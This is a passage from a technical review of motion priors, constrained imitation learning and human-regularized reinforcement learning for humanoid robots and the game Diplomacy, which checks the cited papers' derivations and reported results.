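Protecting the task did not by itself produce a good style. When the clips fit the task poorly, the discriminator can distinguish the robot's movement from the clips too easily, and the robot tended to repeat one part of the walking cycle. To counter this, the team also scored a mirror image of each movement and averaged the two scores. A measure of left–right symmetry then rose from 0.74 to 0.81 on stairs and from 0.64 to 0.72 on stepping stones. ConsMimic also has no way to identify which features of a demonstration are useful, and can only raise or lower the weight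 on the style as a whole.

### Removing the conflict from each update

Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Centric Policy Optimization from Misaligned Motion Priors*, apply the priority to each training update. Let $g^G$ be the task gradient, the direction of change in the policy's parameters that raises the task return fastest, and $g^S$ the equivalent for style. The two conflict when their inner product is negative, because a small step along one then makes the other objective worse. The team looks for the update $h$ that improves the style most without harming the task:

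$$\max_h\; \langle g^S, h\rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \langle g^G, h\rangle \ge 0,\;\; \|h\| \le \epsilon$$

For example, a policy with two parameters might have a task gradient of $(1, 0)$ and a style gradient of $(-0.5, 1)$. Following the style gradient would lower the task return. The solution to the problem above removes the part of the style gradient that opposes the task, which leaves the direction $(0, 1)$. A small step in this direction improves the style and leaves the task return unchanged.

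The paper's algorithm does something else. It moves along $\alpha g^G + (1-\alpha) g^S$, with

$$\alpha = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\langle g^S,\, g^S - g^G\rangle}{\|g^G - g^S\|^2},\, 0,\, 1\right)$$

where clip keeps the result between 0 and 1. (This $\alpha$ is a mixing weight and has nothing to do with the share in ConsMimic.) In the example, $\alpha$ is 0.54 and the direction is $(0.31, 0.46)$, which improves the task and the style at the same rate. If one swaps the two gradients, the direction stays the same, so the formula gives the task no priority. It does ensure that a small enough step harms neither objective. The proof in the appendix arrives at a different weight, equal to one minus this one, which can harm the task when the style gradient is much the larger of the two.

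To save time, the program also calculates $\alpha$ only once per iteration and uses it as an ordinary weight until the next. The experiments therefore tested a weighted sum whose weights adapt during training, rather than a strict rule that the task comes first.

The results are still good. The team trained a simulated Unitree G1 on eight tasks with either task reward alone, AMP at a medium or full style weight, or their own method. The table gives the task returns, which can be compared only within a row.

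| Task | Task reward only | AMP, medium | AMP, full | Adaptive weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural walking | 293 | 218 | 122 | 320 |
| Dog-like gait | 360 | 305 | 57 | 375 |
| Walking on the knees | 282 | 268 | 91 | 320 |
| Navigating to a goal | 8.7 | 5.7 | −54 | 11.8 |
| Tracking a motion | 34 | 22 | −28 | 33 |
| Tracking, harder commands | 32 | 20 | −18 | 31 |
| Punching a target | 23.1 | 10.8 | −62 | 20.9 |
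| Punching without a target | 18.7 | 4.5 | −20 | 17.1 |

The adaptive method beat both versions of AMP on every task. It also beat training on the task reward alone in the first four rows, so the clips must have helped the policy find better ways of doing those tasks. It was slightly behind in the other four, but the gap was clearly larger than the variation between runs only for punching a target. Its style score for natural walking was 108, the same as for AMP with a medium weight, but the scores are not strictly comparable if each policy was scored by the discriminator trained with it.

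Zheng and colleagues attribute AMP's losses to demonstrations that are misaligned with the task, but their figures don't fit this explanation well. The medium style weight reduced the return by 26% with the natural walking clips, which they class as aligned, while the loss was only 5% with the knee-walking clips, which they class as severely misaligned. The size of the style reward relative to the task reward may matter more than how well the clips fit the task.

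Simply adding the rewards can also work better than methods that keep the objectives separate. In *One Policy, Many Styles*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated G1 to walk in a set direction while a user adjusted five features of its gait, such as arm swing and step width. The policy earned 0.761 on the task with summed rewards, 0.409 with separate critics, and 0.393 with PCGrad, a method that removes conflicts between gradients. In a second software framework, it earned 0.870 with summed rewards and 0.865 with separate critics, but the team did not test PCGrad there.

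PCGrad protects all objectives from one another and doesn't favour the task, and the five adjustable features had hand-written rewards, so the study doesn't directly contradict Zheng and colleagues' results. It does show that handling objectives separately doesn't guarantee better task performance. In both frameworks, though, adjusting one gait feature disturbed the others less with separate handling than with a plain sum.

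### Can a weighted sum ever be optimal for the task?

Zheng and colleagues also present a theorem against weighted sums. Suppose every policy with the best possible task return differs from the demonstrations by at least some fixed amount. The theorem then states that, for any task weight $w$ between 0 and 1, no policy that maximises the weighted sum achieves that return. If this were true, tuning $w$ could not fully protect the task.

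A choice between two actions is enough to refute it. Action A is worth 1 and action B is worth 0, and the demonstrator always picks B. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent picks A, so that its average task reward is also $p$. With a perfect discriminator, AMP's least-squares loss measures the divergence

$$\sum \frac{(p_{\text{policy}} - p_{\text{data}})^2}{p_{\text{policy}} + p_{\text{data}}} = p + \frac{p^2}{2-p}$$

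The only policy with the best task return always picks A. Its divergence from the demonstrator is 2, so the theorem's assumption holds. The weighted sum is

$$w\,p - (1-w)\left(p + \frac{p^2}{2-p}\right)$$

and its slope with respect to $p$ is $w - 4(1-w)/(2-p)^2$. The slope falls as $p$ rises. If it is still positive at $p = 1$, always picking A is the best policy, and this is the case whenever $w$ is above 0.8. At weights of 0.5 or less, the best policy always copies the demonstrator. In between it mixes the two, and at a weight of 0.6 it picks A 37% of the time.

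The published proof has a gap. It compares a task-optimal policy with one that has better style, and the second has the higher total only "for sufficiently large improvement" in style, which the assumptions do not guarantee is possible. In the example, with a task weight of 0.9, switching from A to B loses 0.9 in weighted task reward and gains only 0.2 in weighted style.

The conclusion does hold if some small change improves the style while barely reducing the task reward, which is common in robotics. A robot that walks 0.1 metres per second too slowly loses only 0.0025 of the speed reward used for the simulated humanoid, because that reward is nearly flat around its maximum. Even with a small style weight, a slightly wrong speed can then earn more total reward. This may be one reason the A1 trained on dog clips moved a little slower than commanded at every speed. A larger task weight reduces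 such losses but may never eliminate them.

### Learning what a demonstrator avoids

ConsMimic and the method of Zheng and colleagues both aim to put the task first. That suits a robot climbing stairs, where an odd arm swing does little harm. A rule such as never driving into a crowd has to hold even when breaking it would improve the task return, so the task must be the side that gives way:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J^c(\pi) \le b$$

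Here $J$ is the expected task return, $J^c$ is the expected total cost of violations and $b$ is the permitted budget.

A designer could put a motion prior's style score into the constraint, but the score is low for anything unlike the clips, including harmless new behaviour. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) learns only the prohibitions. It assumes that the task reward is known and that the demonstrator pursues it while respecting unstated constraints. The method then infers which states or actions, if forbidden, would explain why the demonstrator earned less reward than it could have.

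In one illustration, two bridges lead to a goal. The reward favours the lower one because it is quicker, but in the real world a lion is standing on it. The simulator has no lion, so an agent trained there takes the lower bridge. The expert takes the upper bridge, and the method infers that something must be wrong with the lower one.

The inference rests on a model in which the demonstrator is more likely to choose routes with a higher reward and never chooses a forbidden one:

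$$P(\tau) \propto \exp(\beta\, r(\tau))\; \mathbb{1}[\tau \text{ is allowed}]$$

Here $\tau$ is a complete route, $r(\tau)$ is its total reward and $\beta$ measures how consistently the demonstrator pursues reward. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the lower and upper bridges are worth 5 and 3. If both were allowed, the demonstrator would take the upper bridge about 12% of the time, and the chance of doing so ten times in a row would be less than one in a billion. A ban on the lower bridge explains the ten upper-bridge crossings far better.

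If the upper bridge were the more valuable one by the same margin, a demonstrator would have a 28% chance of crossing it ten times in a row even without a ban. Demonstrations are therefore strong evidence of a prohibition only when breaking it would have benefited the demonstrator.

In larger environments the method can't consider every possible ban, so a neural network estimates whether each state and action is allowed. Training alternates between two steps. The first trains a policy to maximise the task reward under the current constraints, with a Lagrange multiplier that penalises violations. The second trains the network to give higher estimates for what the demonstrator did and lower estimates for what the policy did. An extra term favours the smallest set of bans that explains the demonstrations.

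In one test of reward hacking, an agent was supposed to drive clockwise around a track and earned 3 points each time it entered a marked tile. An agent trained on the reward alone stepped back and forth onto one tile and earned more than the expert did by driving laps. An agent trained with constraints learned from the expert matched the expert's performance. The method also matched the expert with two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, which had to stay out of a region behind their starting point even though moving backwards was easier.

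A baseline adapted from GAIL, which adds a discriminator's score to the known reward, did just as well in all three tests. It did worse when the team transferred the constraints learned with Ant to two new agents, a simple point-like robot with a different reward and an Ant with two disabled legs. Both agents reached expert-level performance with the inferred constraints. With the baseline's discriminator, they violated no constraints but earned less reward than agents trained without constraints, apparently because the discriminator had ruled out many harmless states along with the forbidden ones.

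The method relies on an accurate task reward. If the reward omits something the demonstrator values, such as a pleasant view from the upper bridge, the method may treat that preference as a constraint. The derivation also assumes that each action has a predictable result, and the learned constraints depend only on the current state and action. The trained policy can still take forbidden actions, because the algorithm allows a small average amount of violation and nothing blocks those actions when the policy runs.

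Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) learns constraints that a demonstrator may occasionally break within a budget, including in environments where actions have uncertain results. A little randomness in the demonstrations improved the learned constraint, but too much made it worse. *Imitating Cost-Constrained Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) addresses an easier problem, in which the cost of each violation is known and the agent must imitate an expert without exceeding a cost limit.

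Enforcing the constraints during training remains difficult. A Lagrange multiplier rises while the policy violates the constraints and is still high when the policy starts to comply. The policy then becomes too cautious, the multiplier falls, and the violations return. The 2022 paper reports these oscillations and uses a simpler penalty instead. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025), which covers rewards that may conflict with the constraints, reports the same instability and says the outcome is sensitive to the multiplier's starting value.

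## What can a motion prior not see?

A motion prior compares a fraction of a second of movement with the clips its designers collected, using only the features they chose. Problems outside those limits don't lower the style reward. A robot can still score well if its legs walk naturally while its arms flail, or if it swings a perfect forehand long before the ball arrives. Researchers have fixed some of these problems by giving the prior more information, such as the forces under the feet or the time until the ball arrives. Judging a whole course of action is harder, because every movement in an unacceptable plan can be normal.

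### Features missing from the reward

Cheng and colleagues measured what happens to a part of the body that the style reward leaves out. They trained a simulated G1 to reach goals in 14 walking styles, using their flow-matching prior (FMP) to generate whole-body reference movements for the robot to match. Some policies got the style reward for matching the whole reference, some for matching only the legs and feet, and others for matching only the waist, torso and arms. All of them still had to match the reference's pelvis movement. The table gives the Fréchet distance from the recordings for each half of the body.

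| Body parts in the style reward | Lower body | Upper body |
|---|---|---|
| Whole body | 6.3 | 16.7 |
| Lower body only | 9.0 | 735 |
| Upper body only | 112 | 17.5 |

The half of the body that the reward covered stayed about as close to the recordings as it did with the full reward, while the other half drifted far from them. In a style called Star, the robot took a wide stance only when the reward covered its legs and spread its arms only when the reward covered its arms. Every policy reached its goals, so task success did not reveal the drift. The arms drifted further than the legs, probably because walking to a goal leaves the legs less freedom.

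A feature can also be present in the input but have too little influence. Peng and colleagues found that a character trained to roll could end up lying still when AMP's discriminator had to infer joint velocities from successive poses. A joint turning at 60 degrees per second moves only 2 degrees in a thirtieth of a second, so the discriminator's score would have to change sharply over those 2 degrees to separate rolling from lying still. The gradient penalty discourages such sharp changes near the recorded movements. When velocity is a separate input, the two cases differ by 60 degrees per second. Peng and colleagues did not test this explanation, but their result shows that designers can't assume a prior will use everything that can be inferred from its inputs.

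### Forces and contacts

Positions and velocities describe a movement but not the forces that produce it. The adversarial dynamics prior (ADP) of Lee and colleagues instead takes as input forces, momentum, and whether each foot is touching the ground. To isolate the effect of these inputs, they trained an AMP prior on the same computed trajectories, converted into full-body movement.

They then pushed a simulated G1 hard enough to change its speed instantly by 3 metres per second. Averaged over four directions, the robot stayed up in 91.4% of trials with ADP, 73.4% with AMP and 5.5% with neither. A push changes the robot's momentum at once but changes its joint angles only as the body reacts. The physical features took 20 milliseconds to get halfway to their greatest deviation from the reference data, and the joint features took 160 milliseconds.

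The success rate depended heavily on the choice of physical features. It fell to 45.3% without momentum and to 30.5% without the signal for foot contact, well below AMP, but only to 82.0% without the contact forces. When a formula that measured the distance to average reference values for the same features replaced the discriminator, the robot stayed up in only 14.1% of trials.

These success rates are better evidence than ADP's 16.7% advantage over AMP in push threshold. Lee and colleagues tested pushes in steps of 16.5 newton-seconds, so the rise from 99 to 115.5 is a single step. AMP's threshold of 99 newton-seconds also conflicts with its success rate, because the AMP robot stayed up only 73.4% of the time at that push. The team's standard was 80% success, so AMP's threshold should be lower and ADP's advantage larger.

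ADP's discriminator receives no joint positions, so it can't penalise an odd posture. Lee and colleagues suggest combining ADP with a prior that receives them. They did not compare ADP with an AMP prior trained on good recordings of people, which might have been a stronger baseline.

### Movement that suits the moment

A movement can be natural but wrong for the situation. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a well-formed tennis swing at the wrong time. An ordinary prior has no information about the ball, so it rewards the swing whenever it happens.

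The remedy is to condition the prior, which means giving it a description of the situation, called the context, along with the movement. The prior then learns how often people make a movement in that context, rather than how often they make it overall. Suppose the recorded player spends 5% of the time swinging, always within half a second of contact, and a policy also swings 5% of the time but always too early. Without context, the frequencies match, so every swing gets a reward of 0.75 under AMP's best possible discriminator. With the time until contact as an extra input, the discriminator compares how often the player and the policy swing at each time before contact. The player never swings as early as the policy does, so the policy's swings get no reward.

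For tennis, the team used seven numbers: three for the point where the racket should meet the ball, three for the direction in which the ball should leave, and one for the time until contact. Reviewers marked the moment of contact in each of 500 recorded strokes, so a program could calculate these numbers for every window of movement. During policy training, the simulator predicts the ball's flight and calculates the same numbers at each step. Designers can use anything as context if they can calculate it for both the recordings and the simulation.

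The team trained policies with AMP, with the score-matching prior (SMP) and with FMP, each with and without the context:

| Prior | Balls hit, no context | Balls hit, with context | Distance from recordings, no context | Distance from recordings, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMP | 3% | 59% | 9.0 | 5.6 |
| SMP | 2% | 80% | 37.7 | 17.9 |
| FMP | 7% | 81% | 32.3 | 14.5 |

None of the priors without context did better than the task reward alone, which produced an 8% hit rate. The hitting reward is so brief that a policy that rarely hits the ball gets almost no guidance on how to prepare the stroke. The conditioned priors provided that guidance. Every policy, including those without context, trained from starting states that the conditioned model had generated, many of them partway through a stroke, so good starting states alone were not enough for a policy to learn to hit the ball reliably.

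The unconditioned AMP policy missed 97% of the balls, even though its movements were closer to the recordings, by Fréchet distance, than those of the conditioned FMP policy. The Fréchet distance compares collections of movements and ignores where the ball was, so a low distance is little evidence that a robot is doing the right thing at the right time.

The effect was smaller in a box-carrying task, where the context was the positions of the box and its destination. The robot put the box down at the goal in 43% of episodes with the task reward alone, 55% with an unconditioned prior and 83% with a conditioned one. The standard deviations between runs were 39, 13 and 1 percentage points, respectively. The task reward already guided the robot through lifting, carrying and lowering the box, so the prior had less to add.

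Conditioning a motion prior on task information weakens the separation between what a robot should do and how it should move. A prior that takes the hitting target and the time until contact as inputs partly specifies the task, so designers can't reuse it for a different sport. The higher hit rates show that demonstrations can teach timing, but the conditioned prior is no longer a task-independent standard of good movement.

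### Deciding which clips apply

Someone or something has to determine which recorded movements suit each context. Cheng and colleagues' reviewers did part of this work by labelling the strokes. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors*, used a fixed rule instead. They trained one discriminator on a clip of a person falling and getting up, and another on a walking clip and a running clip. At each training step, the robot's tilt determined which of them supplied the style reward. The recovery discriminator took over when

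$$|g_z + 1| > 0.6$$

where $g_z$ is the vertical component of gravity measured from the robot's body, equal to −1 when the robot stands upright. The paper gives this threshold as a tilt of about 37 degrees, but $g_z$ is minus the cosine of the tilt, so the formula switches at about 66 degrees.

The walking and running discriminator also received the commanded speed. Its reference samples came from the walking clip at the lowest speeds, from the running clip at the highest, and equally from both halfway between. The prior therefore had no direct example of movement at intermediate speeds, such as jogging, only a mixture of walking and running samples.

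A single policy trained this way enabled a real G1 to get up from both its front and its back, then walk and run, without switching controllers. Lu and colleagues argue that one shared prior would blur recovery and locomotion together. But they did not train a policy with a shared prior for comparison, and they report no success rates.

*Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* replaces the fixed rule with learning. A network gives each pairing of a context $c$ and a recorded movement $x$ a relevance score $R(c,x)$, and the prior weights the recordings accordingly:

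$$w(c,x) = \frac{\exp(\alpha R(c,x))}{\text{average of } \exp(\alpha R(c,x')) \text{ over the recordings}}$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how strongly the weights favour relevant movements. Suppose 90% of the recordings show walking and 10% show running, and the target is far away, so that walking scores 0 and running scores 1. With $\alpha = 3$, running makes up 69% of the weighted recordings. A small additional network, trained on the weighted recordings, then adjusts the ordinary prior's score.

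The relevance scores are learned from the policy's experience. When an action is better than the critic predicted, training raises the score for pairing that movement with that context. A second training term keeps the scores tied to movements in the recordings. By the end of training, the network gave higher scores to long walking clips when the target was close in front of the character, and to fast running clips when it was distant.

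The method raised the task return of AMP policies by 8% to 64% on five simulated tasks, and that of SMP policies by 2% to 16%. It also made AMP less sensitive to unbalanced data. Counting each walking clip a hundred times cut the return by 11.5% with ordinary AMP and by 2.8% with the learned weights. But correct matching explains only part of the benefit. In a ball-dribbling test, randomly shuffled weights gave a competitive final return, though the policy learned more slowly.

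Learning relevance from reward makes the prior more dependent on the task. If a recorded movement exploits a flaw in the task reward, this method tends to score it as relevant. The experiments measured task returns but not the quality of the movement, so the results do not show whether the policies moved less naturally, or by how much. Reweighting also cannot supply a movement that the recordings lack.

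### Recorded behaviours that the policy drops

Policies also fail to reproduce much of what the recordings do contain. Peng and colleagues, who introduced AMP, warned that this mode collapse can leave out behaviours that might suit the task better.

*Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (Li, Hutter and Krause, 2025) describes the usual remedies for this collapse. Some methods, such as *ASE*, reward the policy for giving each code a distinct movement. Others label the clips by type and give the label to both the policy and the discriminator. Labels only confine the collapse to each type, so a policy told to play a backhand could still play the same one every time.

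Even an explicit command doesn't always work. In Cheng and colleagues' tennis experiment, 285 of the recorded strokes were forehands and 215 were backhands, and the context indicated which one to play. Yet one of the three policies trained with the conditioned FMP prior answered almost every command with a forehand. The team measured this with

$$\frac{|p_{\text{FH}} - p_{\text{BH}}|}{p_{\text{FH}} + p_{\text{BH}}}$$

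where $p_{\text{FH}}$ and $p_{\text{BH}}$ are the shares of forehand and backhand commands that the robot answered with a clean hit of the right kind. A robot that managed 60% of the forehands and 20% of the backhands would score 0.5.

The imbalance averaged 0.24 when the program mixed heavy noise into the robot's movement before generating the reference, and 0.73 when it mixed in light noise. Light noise leaves the robot's swing largely intact, so a robot that plays a forehand when it should play a backhand tends to get a forehand as its reference, and the style reward then reinforces the mistake. Heavy noise hides more of the swing and lets the context determine the stroke.

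A policy can fail more completely by learning a motion that resembles only part of a clip, as when AMP's front-flip became a forward shuffle. Suppose, as an invented example, that a fifth of the clip shows the character upright and the policy reproduces only that part. It then makes each of those movements five times as often as the clip does, so a perfect discriminator gives it a style reward of $1 - (5/6)^2$, or about 0.31 per step. A complete flip would earn 0.75 per step, but a character that tries to flip and falls may earn nothing for the rest of the episode, so the policy can earn more by repeating the safe fragment than by attempting the flip.

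Zhang and colleagues warn of another degenerate solution in *PDM*, which can reward its tracking policy and its task policy for resembling each other. If that reward is too strong, the two policies can converge on behaviour that neither follows the clip nor does the task. They would still score perfectly on resemblance, because the discriminator can't tell them apart.

Designers therefore need to measure coverage separately. In *MaskAdapt*, Park and colleagues counted how often a character visited each part of the reference motion and converted the counts into a score near 1 for broad coverage and near 0 for collapse. If this score is the usual normalised entropy, as its symbol suggests, a policy that divides its time equally among only 10 of 100 parts would score 0.5. The score can reveal missing behaviours but not whether they matter for the task.

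### Faults in the recordings

A prior treats every regular feature of the clips as part of the style. *StyleLoco* (Ma, Meng and colleagues, 2025) trained a Unitree H1 humanoid with two discriminators, one for the movements of a capable walking controller and one for recordings of people. When the recordings showed a person limping, the robot limped too, in simulation and in reality. The team wanted the limp as a test of unusual styles, but the discriminator received nothing that marked it as deliberate, so an actor with an unnoticed injury would have had the same effect.

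Faults in the conversion to the robot's body enter the prior in the same way. Keeping them out takes a lot of work, as Cheng and colleagues' appendix shows. After retargeting, the feet in their walking clips floated a few centimetres above the ground most of the time, so they lowered every frame. For tennis, they reconstructed players' movements from video, automatically discarded results with sliding feet or sudden jumps, and reviewed the rest by hand. The racket still did not reliably face the direction of the swing, so they used software to correct the robot's wrist in every stroke. For box carrying, they kept 56 of 312 clips, removing those in which a foot hit the box, among others.

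The prior did not help with this cleaning because its only standard of good movement is the clips, so people had to decide what counted as a fault. Their choice of clips can also prevent ambiguity. Ma and colleagues chose clips whose speeds barely overlapped, because the policy could not have determined which style to use if two styles had the same speed.

### Acceptable steps in an unacceptable plan

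Most seriously, a motion prior cannot see the purpose of a movement. The original AMP discriminator takes as input two moments a thirtieth of a second apart, and FMP takes 0.2 seconds of motion. Li and colleagues put the usual range for discriminators at two to eight frames. These windows are too short to show what a sequence of movements will lead to.

Peng and colleagues showed how freely a policy can combine recorded movements. They asked a simulated humanoid to hit a target that might be some distance away, and trained the prior on 15 clips, about four minutes in total. Each clip showed either walking or punching, and none showed both. The policy still learned to walk up to the target and punch it, earning 0.73 of the maximum task return. This is a great advantage for animators, who don't have to record every combination a character might need.

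The same freedom is a problem if a motion prior is meant to keep an agent's plans acceptable. The discriminator received the character's movements but not the target, so the same walk and punch would have earned the same style reward if the target had been a bystander.

The argument also applies to nonviolent movements. A household robot that learns from clips of people carrying boxes and dropping rubbish into a bin could carry a box of family photographs to the bin and drop it in, and each short movement would match the recordings. The style return is a discounted sum of scores for short windows of motion, so apart from the discounting, it depends on how often each window occurs, not on their order. Whether a plan does harm often depends on the order, the object involved or what happens afterwards, so two plans can earn the same style return when only one of them is acceptable.

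The clips rule out some sequences of movements, such as going straight from a walk into the middle of a backflip. But people pass through ordinary standing and walking poses between most activities, which gives a policy many places to switch from one to another. Policies can also learn transitions that weren't recorded. When Peng and colleagues added clips of people getting up from the ground, the character learned to tuck into a roll as it fell forwards so that it could get up sooner, although no clip showed anyone doing this.

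A motion prior is meant to make movement natural, not to evaluate plans. The task reward and any explicit constraints determine where the robot goes and what it touches. This division is sensible for robots that walk and carry boxes, as long as nobody treats a high style reward as evidence that the plan is safe.

### Longer windows and goals

A designer could try to extend the prior to plans by lengthening its window. Lee and colleagues tested window lengths for ADP and found that more was better only up to a point:

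| Steps in the window | Pushes survived |
|---|---|
| 1 | 28.1% |
| 4 | 49.2% |
| 8 | 91.4% |
| 16 | 33.6% |

One step was too short to show how the robot shifted its weight from foot to foot. With 16 steps, the discriminator had twice as many inputs as with 8, and small timing differences between the reference data and the robot added up. The team suggests the discriminator may have given these differences too much importance. The test covered recovery from pushes, with reference data from a simplified model, so the best length for other purposes could be quite different. But the test shows that a longer window can make a prior worse even when the extra steps contain relevant information.

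Longer windows also need more data. Cheng and colleagues' 24 minutes of tennis divide into 7,200 separate windows of 0.2 seconds but only 144 of ten seconds. The number of possible sequences also grows rapidly with length. If there are ten kinds of short movement, there are 100,000 possible sequences of five. A prior trained on only a few hundred of them would give most of the others a low score, including the harmless ones.

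More data would not remove the trade-off between using a longer window and allowing new combinations of motions. If the window had covered both the approach and the punch, a perfect discriminator would have rejected the humanoid's solution to the target task, whether the target was a punchbag or a person, because no clip contained the whole sequence. Longer windows suppress new combinations in general, and the ability to make them was the reason for using a motion prior instead of tracking a clip.

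Conditioning on a goal is a more compact approach. In tennis, a single number, the time until contact, gave a 0.2-second window some information about an event up to a few seconds away. A prior could similarly receive the identity of the object in front of the robot or the purpose of the current instruction. It could then reward a punch aimed at a punchbag but not one aimed at a person.

However, each addition to the context leaves fewer recordings for each combination of values. A contact point and a horizontal direction take four numbers to specify, not counting time. Dividing each number into five ranges gives 625 combinations, more than the 500 strokes in the dataset. Those strokes were enough because a network can interpolate between neighbouring tennis shots, but it is much less clear how it should interpolate between a punchbag and a person. With a small dataset, the model may also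 use the context to identify individual clips. Cheng and colleagues had only 56 box-carrying clips, so they added random errors of about 5 centimetres to the recorded destinations to stop the model from identifying each clip by its exact destination.

The designer also has to know in advance which facts matter and collect demonstrations in which they vary. Recordings of people hitting punchbags in an empty gym don't show what they would do if someone stood in the way. A goal-conditioned prior would need clips of demonstrators waiting for a bystander or walking around them, with the bystander's position included in the context.

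## Can the same idea govern decisions as well as movements?

Designers can keep an agent's decisions close to human ones, much as a style reward keeps its movements close to recorded ones. They usually train a reference policy to imitate people, then penalise a second policy for departing from it. Researchers have used this penalty to train agents for the board game Diplomacy and for simulated driving. The resulting agents mostly did better with people, or with recordings of people, than agents trained only with copies of themselves. There is much less evidence on whether the penalty keeps an agent away from harmful strategies.

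In one respect, decisions are easier to compare than movements. A game record lists every move, and a program can work out a car's steering and acceleration from its recorded path. The reference policy can therefore learn by behavioural cloning, without a discriminator.

### A price on departing from the reference

Suppose an agent can choose among several actions. Let $Q(a)$ be the value of action $a$, $\tau(a)$ the probability that the reference policy takes it, and $\pi(a)$ the probability that the agent does. The agent should maximise

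$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$$

where $\beta$ is the price, in units of value, of each nat of divergence. The probabilities must add up to 1, and a Lagrange multiplier $\mu$ enforces this. Setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(a)$ to zero gives

$$Q(a) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)} - \beta - \mu = 0$$

Since $\beta$ and $\mu$ are the same for every action, the solution is

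$$\pi(a) = \frac{\tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\beta}}{\sum_b \tau(b)\, e^{Q(b)/\beta}}$$

Multiplying each of the reference policy's probabilities by a factor that grows with the action's value, $Q(a)$, and then rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives the best policy. In a task with many steps, the formula still holds if $Q(a)$ includes later rewards and penalties.

Suppose the reference policy takes one action once in 1,000 times, and that action is worth 1 more than any of the others, which are all equally good. With $\beta = 0.1$, the formula multiplies its odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and the agent takes it 96% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$, the factor is only 7.4, and the agent takes it 0.7% of the time. The same penalty can nearly eliminate a rare action or barely affect it, depending on the penalty's weight, $\beta$. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so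 their scale matters too, as it does with a style weight. If the reference policy never takes an action, neither does the agent, but a neural network normally gives every available action at least a tiny probability.

Some teams penalise the divergence in the other direction, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau \,\|\, \pi)$, and the formula does not apply to that version. It mainly penalises an agent for dropping actions that the reference policy takes. In the example with a weight of 0.5, the best policy would take the rare action about 50% of the time instead of 0.7%, because it would still take the reference policy's usual action the other half of the time.

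### Compatibility and restraint

An agent that stays close to human decisions might be more compatible with people who expect human conventions, such as driving on a particular side of the road. It might also avoid a harmful strategy that people avoid, even if that strategy would earn it more reward.

An agent can fit in with others without showing restraint, and the reverse is also possible. A policy that imitates speeding drivers would fit in well with fast traffic but be no safer than those drivers. A car that crawled along a motorway might show restraint, but other drivers would not expect it.

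### Why practice against oneself is not enough

Self-play trains an agent against copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. In a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play can in principle find a strategy that doesn't lose on average to any opponent. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain why this guarantee doesn't hold when players need to cooperate. There may be countless workable conventions, but people use only a few, and nothing in self-play leads agents to those few. For example, agents that invented a way to communicate through self-play would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

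Diplomacy mixes cooperation and competition. Seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe and try to control a majority of its 34 supply centres. They all reveal their orders at the same time, and a player can order a unit to support another player's unit. In the no-press version, players can't talk, so they have to propose alliances through their moves.

An earlier agent, DORA, learned this game by self-play without human data. It was superhuman in a two-player version but did poorly in the full game unless the other players were copies of itself. Training on human games first does not reliably solve this problem. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a network to imitate players in more than 150,000 human games, then trained it further by self-play. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, the extra training made the agent stronger against other self-play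 agents but weaker against agents that imitated people.

### Searching for moves near human play

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) keeps the imitation policy as a permanent anchor. On each turn, its Diplomacy agent takes up to 30 likely actions for each player from a network that imitates people. A second network, also trained on human games, estimates how good the results would be. The agent then repeatedly adjusts every player's policy, penalizing its KL divergence from the imitation policy. As the adjustments become small, each policy approaches the formula above, with the value of an action averaged over what the other players do.

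The team tested different penalty weights, measuring how well the agent scored against six copies of the imitation policy and how often it predicted the orders that people had given. With $\beta = 0.1$, the agent predicted human orders about as well as the imitation policy did and scored 1.4 times as much. With $\beta = 0.001$, it beat a search without the penalty by about 5% on score and 6% on prediction. DORA predicted only 29.1% of human orders.

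The team found a similar pattern in chess, using a standard search method that implicitly penalises divergence from a starting policy. A network that imitated strong amateurs predicted 53.2% of their moves. Adding search raised this to 54.3%, but weakening the penalty too much lowered it to 52.4%. Even a designer who only wants to predict people may do better with a policy that looks ahead, since people do too.

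### Playing Diplomacy with people

Bakhtin and colleagues combined this search with self-play training to produce two agents, Diplodocus-Low and Diplodocus-High. The imitation policy stayed fixed as the anchor while the agents learned better estimates of who was winning. Because players differ in how closely they follow typical human play, the search draws each player's weight at random from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The agent chooses its own move with the lowest weight, except on the first turn, when it uses 0.01.

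A weight of 0.0001 restricts the agent very little. By the formula, a move that people make once in 1,000 times becomes as likely as all the others combined if it is worth 0.0007 more than they are, on a scale where the highest possible score is 1. With a weight of 0.1, it would have to be worth 0.69 more. So when the agent chooses its move, it uses the imitation policy mainly to forecast what the other players will do.

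The team tested four agents in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that one player was an AI but not which one. An average player would score about 14%.

| Agent | Training | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a human anchor | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a human anchor | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
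| BRBot | Practice against the imitation policy | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play only | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

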